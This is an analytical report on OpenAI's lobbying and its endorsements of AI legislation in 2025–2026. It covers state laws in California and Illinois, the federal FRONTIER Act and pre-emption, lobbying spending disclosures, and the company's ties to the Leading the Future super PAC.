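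Lehane told Politico he had modeled the plan on the tech industry's data privacy campaign. Lobbyists had secured nearly identical privacy laws in many states while Congress failed to pass one. Privacy advocates disliked the results, particularly because the laws stopped people from suing over violations. Lehane said OpenAI, by contrast, was asking states for relatively strong rules that would reassure a public increasingly hostile to AI.

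The first laws were in California and New York. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, requires certain developers of advanced models to publish their safety frameworks, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers (Ramos, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). New York's RAISE Act has similar transparency and reporting rules. Politico reported that OpenAI's lobbyists had substantial input into both laws, which largely reflected the company's preferences and created little new liability. Lehane said the company had been especially successful with the two governors, who worried that their states would lose a share of the AI economy if they adopted strict rules.

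OpenAI now lists both laws among those it has supported, but Calvin says the company worked to weaken them. These accounts can both be true, because a company can lobby to soften a bill and then endorse the result, but the list of endorsements alone would not show any earlier lobbying.

OpenAI backed two quite different AI bills in Illinois in 2026. In April it supported SB 3444, which would limit AI developers' liability when their models contribute to severe harm. In May it endorsed SB 315, which added mandatory audits by outside firms to the rules California and New York already had. If both became law, developers would give outsiders more access in exchange for legal protection, a bargain OpenAI had already proposed to the federal government in 2025.

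The audits surprised Calvin, who had expected OpenAI to push Illinois to copy the other two states and leave audits out. He told Politico that the company's earlier lobbying had looked "extremely reactive and haphazard" but that Illinois looked like a deliberate reset. His view is good evidence that the change was real, because he had strong reason to doubt it. In July, a summary of federal legislation from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, listed SB 315 among existing state statutes.

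OpenAI had also changed its position on liability by then. Its plan for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), came out on 2 June and said that liability rules "should not provide blanket safe harbors from responsibility". That wording rules out a complete exemption but allows a partial one.

OpenAI wanted states to have a limited role in regulating AI. In a July post, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) listed what state laws should contain: a published safety framework with risk assessments, incident reporting, and independent audits. He warned that adding much else would lead to "policy creep". He also said states should not conduct highly technical reviews of models, because federal experts had the security clearances and resources for that work.

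### The California bills of September 2026

Less than two months later, OpenAI relaxed that last position. On 9 September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) announced the company's support for four more California bills. One of them, SB 813, sets up a process for the state to designate independent organizations that can assess AI risks. Lehane still preferred that the federal government require such assessments, but wrote that California could help establish the rules until Congress acted.

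A companion bill, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. OpenAI endorsed both bills after the legislature had passed them, so its support could have influenced only Newsom, who signed them. Both laws mainly concern auditors. They should make audits more trustworthy, and they will affect OpenAI when other laws require it to hire an auditor.

AB 1864 has even less to do with OpenAI's own conduct. It regulates the supply of synthetic DNA and is meant to stop people from making biological weapons with AI's help. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1864 (Berman)* (2026) describes a ban on making or selling benchtop synthesis machines in the state unless the manufacturer follows a federal screening framework. Synthetic gene suppliers would also have to screen. The bill became law on 30 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 1864*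 (2026).

Of the four, only SB 1119 would place substantial duties on chatbot companies. It covers companion chatbots that children and teenagers use, and would require age checks, risk assessments, independent audits, parental controls and protection from harmful content. It follows a 2025 law, SB 243, that required chatbot companies to set up procedures for responding to users who talk about suicide. Newsday reported that OpenAI praised Newsom for signing that law, which the head of a children's advocacy group dismissed as "heavily watered down".

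The new bill would require much more, and OpenAI backed it before the September announcement. In a letter to Newsom dated 28 August, OpenAI (2026) said it "strongly supports" SB 1119. The company pointed to similar protections it had already built, and Lehane mentioned ChatGPT's stronger defaults for teenagers and its break reminders. Those features reduce the cost of complying, but they do not replace an outside audit. The state Senate passed the bill 39–0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). By the time of Lehane's post, it was on its way to the governor.

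Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the four bills but did not say which. He said the company had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI models' capabilities.

### Mandatory national rules and the FRONTIER Act

In the September post, Lehane also called for mandatory national safety requirements for the few companies that build the most capable models. In March 2025, OpenAI had asked the federal government for a "purely voluntary" scheme, but Lehane now wrote that voluntary commitments were no longer enough and that Congress should act before it adjourned. He added that OpenAI expected to support laws that "materially" raised safety standards, even if it would have written them differently.

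Six days later, at a roundtable with lawmakers in Washington, Lehane backed the part of the FRONTIER Act that would require independent reviews of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had introduced the bill in the House in July.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows how the bill's duties grow with the size of the developer. Any company that trains a frontier model would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. A large developer would also have to publish a safety framework and have its compliance audited every year. The strictest rules would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue that spent at least $10 billion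 on AI development over three years, a group that almost certainly includes OpenAI.

Each of these companies would have to hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization", whose reviewers could see the company's unredacted records at any time. They would judge whether its precautions were good enough, which is harder than checking whether it had kept its own promises. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe. If the reviewers found that a catastrophe was imminent, they would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could order the company to suspend work on the model. A developer that broke the verification rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

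CBS News described the endorsement as the first time OpenAI had supported a federal mandate for outside assessment. It was the first time OpenAI had backed a bill in Congress containing such a mandate, but the company had proposed a mandate itself in June. Its plan called for annual audits of large developers and periodic technical assessments by federally certified organizations.

OpenAI's support for the bill was also partial. Its June plan called for a federal center to test the most capable models before release, but "not to approve or block deployments". If the center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would give the government a power that this plan withheld, and OpenAI does not appear to have endorsed them. OpenAI may be moving closer to the bill's position, since Lehane's September post also called for shared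 standards on when AI development should slow down or stop.

The bill did not advance quickly. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) recorded the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that no AI bill approved by a committee over the summer had come before the full House.

### Does OpenAI back only rules that cost it little?

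The table groups the main laws by who would carry the duty.

| Law | Who would carry the duty | OpenAI's position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake bill | People who distribute deepfakes | Supported, 2024 and 2026 | In a Senate committee |
| Administrators bill | The EAC | Supported, May 2026 | In a Senate committee |
| DEFIANCE Act | People who make or share sexual deepfakes | Supported, June 2026 | Passed the Senate |
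| NO FAKES Act | Distributors, platforms and makers of dedicated cloning tools | Supported since 2024 | Approved by a Senate committee |
| California AB 1864 | Gene-synthesis companies | Supported, September 2026 | Law |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Mainly AI auditors and assessors | Supported, September 2026 | Law |
| California SB 1047 | AI developers | Opposed, 2024 | Vetoed |
| California AB 3211 | AI companies and large platforms | Supported, 2024 | Died in the state Senate |
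| Illinois SB 315 | AI developers | Supported, May 2026 | Law |
| California SB 1119 | Companies that run companion chatbots | Supported, August 2026 | Passed the legislature |
| FRONTIER Act | AI developers, with most duties on the largest | Supported the audit provisions, September 2026 | In House committees |

The top half of the table fits the cynical view that OpenAI supports laws when they apply to others, and the election bills are among the clearest examples. Even the four bills in the September announcement would restrict OpenAI less than they appeared to, since three of them mainly regulate auditors or gene-synthesis companies.

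But OpenAI's endorsement in Illinois is hard to explain on the cynical view. The company could have asked for the same law as in California and New York, which would have cost less to comply with and fit its argument that state laws should match. Instead, it endorsed a stricter bill while the legislature was still working on it. OpenAI also endorsed SB 1119 and the verification clause in the FRONTIER Act, both of which would impose real duties on it, after a year in which it could have kept quiet.

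Audit fees are small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. The loss of control is a more serious concern, because the auditors might find something embarrassing or dangerous. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to publish a redacted version of each assessment, and a bad enough finding could lead to a government order to stop work.

OpenAI would also benefit commercially from the rule. Anthropic, Google and other large developers would have to submit to the same audits, so OpenAI would not fall behind them by being careful. Audits might also reassure customers and voters, as Lehane openly hopes. These benefits would not lower the cost of complying with the rule.

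A narrower criticism is better supported, which is that OpenAI has been much more willing to let outsiders inspect its work than to let the government stop it or a court make it pay for a catastrophe. It opposed SB 1047, which combined audits with the threat of a lawsuit, and later backed audits in Illinois alongside a separate bill to limit liability. It supported the FRONTIER Act's inspectors but did not endorse the emergency orders their findings could trigger. The softer language on liability in June and on slowing development in September suggests this could change too, but a policy paper commits the company to much less than support for a bill does.

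### From overriding state laws to copying them

OpenAI has wanted federal law to override some state AI laws since at least March 2025, when the White House was collecting ideas for a national AI plan. In OpenAI's submission, Lehane (2025) complained that state legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills that year. He proposed that companies that voluntarily shared information about their models with the federal government should get protection from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models. He cited SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed six months earlier, as an example of such rules.

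Insurance Journal (2025) quoted Lehane as saying the incentive was "that you don't have to go through the state stuff". The submission contained no request for binding federal rules to replace the state ones. If Congress had agreed, a company could have avoided a state's safety law by joining a voluntary program.

The proposal would probably have left in place state laws against sharing fake videos of candidates, because OpenAI's request was limited to rules on "frontier model security". Its mention of the 781 bills, which covered many uses of AI, could give the impression that OpenAI opposed them all.

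A broader proposal that year, from House Republicans, would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. It could have suspended many of the deepfake laws, but the Senate rejected it 99–1 in July 2025. President Trump then called in November for "one Federal Standard" and signed an executive order the next month to pursue it (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). An executive order cannot by itself cancel state statutes, and OpenAI had conceded in its own submission that pre-emption would take an act of Congress.

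In a March 2026 newsletter, OpenAI was still arguing for federal standards over state ones, according to Tech Jack Solutions. Two months later, Lehane was promoting reverse federalism. OpenAI still wanted a single national standard, but now treated state laws as a draft of it.

OpenAI made its new position explicit in its June plan, under which Congress would adopt the requirements that California, New York and Illinois had in common, add federal testing, and then pre-empt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". States would remain free to legislate on other subjects, and the plan gave youth protection, electricity and the environment, and AI education as examples. Elections were not among these examples, but they were also not among the risks that OpenAI wanted to reserve for Congress, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and humans losing control of AI.

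Obernolte and Trahan released a draft bill the same week, the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group complaining that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, Lehane called the sponsors' work a productive step and many of its provisions "worthy of support", but he did not endorse the draft. It would have displaced state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A state ban on distributing deepfakes regulates how people use AI, so the draft should have left it in force. A state law requiring developers to build watermarks into their models would have been easier to challenge.

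*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) is more precise about which state laws it would block. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers handle that risk, and the reporting of safety incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property in a single incident. Ordinary election deepfakes fall far below that threshold. The bill also expressly preserves states' power to regulate people who use AI, including through criminal and consumer protection law.

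So the FRONTIER Act would leave the election-deepfake laws of all 31 states in place. It would probably leave state watermarking rules in place too, because labeling fake videos is unrelated to mass casualties. The version of NO FAKES introduced in 2025 has its own pre-emption clause, which would displace some state claims over digital replicas but exempts state laws on election-related ones.

The deepfake bill has no such exception, and because it would be part of the Federal Election Campaign Act, it might override state deepfake laws in federal races. OpenAI endorsed the bill to fight election deepfakes, but of all the federal bills the company has backed, this one is the most likely to weaken state laws against them. OpenAI probably did not intend this, since the problem comes from an old clause in campaign finance law and the company has never publicly said that it wants those state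 laws gone.

OpenAI has not tried to harmonize state laws on election deepfakes either, although they fit Lehane's complaint about a patchwork. Reverse federalism could in principle produce one short label that every state accepted, but OpenAI has used that strategy only for frontier safety, where its own compliance costs are at stake.

Critics see another inconsistency in the company's politics. While Lehane was praising state laws, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund a super PAC that wants Congress to override them. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, argued that the two efforts are consistent if OpenAI's concern is who writes the rules. That explains New York and California in 2025 rather well, but not why OpenAI endorsed bills in September 2026 that it had earlier declined to support and that the legislature had passed anyway.

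OpenAI does not appear to have announced a new position on pre-emption between September and early December. Its existing position was that Congress should set binding safety rules and displace state laws on the same risks, and that states should keep legislating until then. Lehane said in September that matching laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place", a concession to states that might want to go further than Illinois.

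## OpenAI's lobbying money and what the endorsement was worth

OpenAI set two quarterly records for federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, but there is no public sign that it spent any of the money on the two election bills. Meanwhile, its president helped fund a super PAC whose main goal was a national AI law that would override state laws.

### What a federal lobbying report discloses

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, companies that employ lobbyists must report on their lobbying every three months. They must estimate their total lobbying spending to the nearest $10,000 and list their lobbyists' names, the subjects the lobbyists discussed, and the chambers and agencies they contacted. Companies don't have to disclose which side they took, which members of Congress their lobbyists met, or how much they spent on each subject.

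OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists $890,000 in total spending for the last quarter of 2025. Four employees lobbied on artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy. They approached both chambers of Congress, the White House, and the Commerce and Labor departments. The law asks companies to list bill numbers as far as practicable, but OpenAI listed none.

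Outside lobbying firms file their own reports on their clients. According to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of corporate influence on government, OpenAI paid four such firms a total of $330,000 in the first quarter of 2026. Miller Strategies received the most, $150,000, for "general issues regarding AI research and deployment". Akin Gump listed subjects including AI legislation, data centers and the workforce. DLA Piper and Mercury Public Affairs described their work just as broadly. OpenAI's own total should already include these fees, so adding them would count them twice.

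### How much OpenAI spent

The table shows what OpenAI and two competitors spent in the first half of 2026, with the main subjects they reported for the second quarter.

| Company | January–March | April–June | Main subjects, April–June |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1.02 million | $1.2 million | Copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, privacy |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million | Export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards |
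| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million | Children's online safety, privacy, AI transparency, energy infrastructure |

OpenAI's lobbying spending had grown quickly. It spent $560,000 in the first quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and $920,000 in the third, according to the lobbying tracker Legis1. Anthropic's spending grew faster, partly because of its dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

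Lobbying spending rose again in the third quarter. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news division of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO). The combined figure does not show how much of the increase came from OpenAI. Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

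OpenAI's lobbying operation was therefore mid-sized for the technology industry. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had 86 federal lobbyists in the first quarter. But OpenAI did not need that many to press for a bill stuck in one Senate committee. Its small team knew Congress well and, according to Legis1, included a former deputy chief of staff to the Republican senator Lindsey Graham and a former general counsel of the Senate Judiciary Committee.

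### Whether OpenAI lobbied for the election bills

OpenAI probably paid for some work on the deepfake bill in the previous Congress. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, which covers 2023 and 2024, lists four bills that came up in the company's lobbying, including the deepfake bill, then numbered S. 2770. It names two lobbyists, neither of whom was on OpenAI's in-house team in late 2025. One, Tony Samp, had advised Senator Martin Heinrich, the sponsor of another bill on the list. The record does not give OpenAI's position on S. 2770 or show how much time the lobbyists spent on it.

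There is no similar trace of either election bill in 2026. OpenAI endorsed them on 27 May, so any lobbying around the announcement belonged in its report for April to June. Axios listed the subjects OpenAI disclosed for those months, and elections were not among them. There also seems to be no evidence that OpenAI's own staff or its outside firms worked on the bills that summer.

Despite that omission, OpenAI may still have lobbied on the bills. Its staff could have raised the deepfake bill with a senator and reported the conversation under "artificial intelligence". Lobbying on the administrators bill could fit under "cybersecurity", since OpenAI supported it on cybersecurity grounds. The reports also name only people who count as lobbyists, and an executive who spends little time lobbying may not. A call from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to a committee chair might not appear in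 the report.

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists a dozen bills by number, on subjects such as chip exports, military AI, children's safety and jobs, but neither election bill. Since Anthropic named so many bills, it would probably have named these too if it had worked on them. One can't infer the same from a bill's absence in OpenAI's reports, because OpenAI named no bills in late 2025.

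OpenAI's work on state legislation is easier to trace. According to the Revolving Door Project, in 2025 it paid one firm $151,250 to lobby in California on AI and privacy, including SB 53, the state's frontier safety law, and another $137,500 to lobby in New York on AI policy, including the RAISE Act. It also founded and funded a political committee in California to promote a ballot initiative on children and AI. No comparable effort is visible for the two election bills in 2026, though differences in disclosure rules may explain part of the contrast.

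### Leading the Future

Far more money went into elections than into OpenAI's lobbying. Leading the Future, a super PAC, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in commitments. The Brennan Center reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, had pledged $50 million. They gave $25 million, about five times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying from 2023 to 2025. In September 2026, The New York Times reported that they had backed out of giving the rest (cited in Rozen, 2026, *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*). The other leading donors were Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm has invested in OpenAI.

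Leading the Future opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" and wants one national law to override state AI laws. It has a Democratic arm, Think Big; a Republican arm, American Mission; and an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, that does not have to disclose its donors. By April 2026, the network said it had raised more than $140 million, a total that includes affiliated groups, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In June, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) gave a figure of more than $75 million for Leading the Future.

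Its biggest fight was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. The group spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards and receives much of its money from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him.

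Bores lost, but Leading the Future gained little because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. A critic quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted that the group had not publicly celebrated and thought the group knew it wasn't responsible for the defeat. The critic was guessing, but the spending figures make it hard to attribute the defeat to the group's money alone.

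The group did worse in the general election. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, according to Stan's figures. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the group had also spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win a Republican House primary in North Carolina, and that she lost in November.

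Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Those victories are weak evidence of its influence, because the candidates would almost certainly have won anyway. White argued that AI and cryptocurrency groups give small sums to likely winners to gain their loyalty and improve the groups' win rates. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

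### Whether the group targeted sponsors of deepfake laws

Leading the Future does not appear to have supported or attacked any of the deepfake bill's sponsors because of the bill. Amy Klobuchar, its lead sponsor, was running for governor of Minnesota, and Josh Hawley was not up for election. A different group, the conservative AI organization Alliance for a Better Future, spent $810,000 supporting co-sponsor Susan Collins in Maine, where she lost.

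The super PAC could still weaken state laws on election deepfakes by campaigning for federal pre-emption, even if it never runs an ad about deepfakes. Andy Barr, a Republican Senate candidate in Kentucky whom it supported, told a newspaper in March that he favored federal legislation blocking states from regulating AI. If broad enough, such a law could override state deepfake laws.

### How far OpenAI stood from the group

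In its 1 June 2026 statement on political advocacy, OpenAI said it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign and had no employee-funded political committee. It described the Brockmans' support for Leading the Future as personal, and said it did not direct the group or have "visibility into their operations". It also said that no outside political group represented its views.

Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that the statement followed a tense May meeting at which employees pressed Chris Lehane about the group. Some employees welcomed the statement, and one researcher said they could now show it to congressional staff.

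The statement did not mention that Lehane had advised on setting up the super PAC and its affiliates. OpenAI acknowledged that he was consulted but said he had no current involvement. People in AI policy circles also believed he had chosen Josh Vlasto, one of the group's two leaders, and neither OpenAI nor the group denied this when Transformer asked.

Nathan Leamer, the head of Build American AI, told Transformer in a text message on 3 May that four entities funded him and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Vlasto and his co-leader, Zac Moffat, made all the decisions. OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

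Leamer's messages are hard to dismiss because he was in a position to know who paid for his work. He may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for its president, though that would not explain the word "corporate". The public evidence shows that a senior OpenAI executive helped set up the group, and that OpenAI omitted this when it described its distance from the group. This does not prove the Tech Oversight Project's accusation that OpenAI told "outright lies".

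Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in gifts to AI-linked super PACs and nonprofits from donors including OpenAI, Anthropic, Brockman and Altman. Because the total combines companies with individuals, it doesn't show that OpenAI itself paid for Leading the Future. Anthropic, by contrast, gave at least $40 million of its own money to Public First Action, according to Rozen.

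The group's positions also moved closer to OpenAI's in 2026. Build American AI endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which requires outside audits of AI developers, after OpenAI did. Leading the Future supported the RAISE Act despite having spent millions against Bores. This could mean that OpenAI influenced the group, or that both were responding to the same public hostility to AI. But Leading the Future kept spending on candidates who opposed strict regulation.

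### Why OpenAI endorsed the bills

OpenAI says it wants to stop people from using AI to deceive voters. In 2024 its spokesperson called the deepfake bill "an important step". There is decent evidence that the company meant it. OpenAI's lobbying record from that period includes the bill, and the company repeated its support two years later, when few people were paying attention. It also has a selfish reason to want the ban. A notorious deepfake made with ChatGPT would damage its reputation, and the law would put the blame on the person who spread it.

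The lack of visible effort is evidence against strong commitment but not against sincerity, because companies agree with many bills that they do nothing to pass. OpenAI's own products are harder to reconcile with the endorsement, because its image generator was still making fakes of candidates in October.

Axios's 2024 explanation, that the endorsement would earn OpenAI goodwill and a part in discussions about the bills, fits that year well because the committee was about to vote. It fits 2026 less well. The committee had not taken up either bill, so there were few negotiations to join, and Klobuchar was running for an office outside Congress. OpenAI may have cared more about public opinion that spring. It was releasing an election plan and trying to look responsible before the midterms, and endorsing two bipartisan bills helped with that. The employees' complaints about Leading the Future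 gave it another reason to show support for regulation, but there is no evidence that they influenced the choice of bills.

Critics take a harsher view of OpenAI's policy work in general. The Revolving Door Project quoted a description of OpenAI's April 2026 proposals on industrial policy as "corporate reputation management" that helped the company resist oversight "where it counts". Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a political group that opposes Leading the Future, told Rozen that some industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation" because they know what the public thinks. Neither criticism was about the election bills, but both suggest an obvious reading of the endorsement, that it was an easy substitute for supporting tougher rules.

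OpenAI gave up little by supporting the election bills, and it did not publicly endorse the AI Labeling Act, which would bind it directly. The Brockmans' donation makes the suspicion more reasonable, because OpenAI's president was helping to pay for campaigns against supporters of AI regulation around the time the company announced its support for legislation.

But the critics' case has weaknesses. The Revolving Door Project wrote that OpenAI spent its $1.02 million in the first quarter "to stymie regulation", but a lobbying report cannot show this because the form does not record the company's position. The endorsement also does not seem to have displaced other legislation. Senators went on to introduce the AI Labeling Act, and no lawmaker is known to have abandoned a stricter bill because OpenAI supported a milder one. OpenAI also backed mandatory outside audits of its own work that year,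 which weakens the claim that it was using easy endorsements to avoid hard ones.

OpenAI most likely agreed with both bills, stood to gain some goodwill by saying so, and did not care enough to put visible effort into passing them. An endorsement is most informative when the endorser has to give something up. By supporting audits, OpenAI showed lawmakers that it would accept outside inspection of its work, but its endorsement of the election bills showed only that it did not object to rules for other people.
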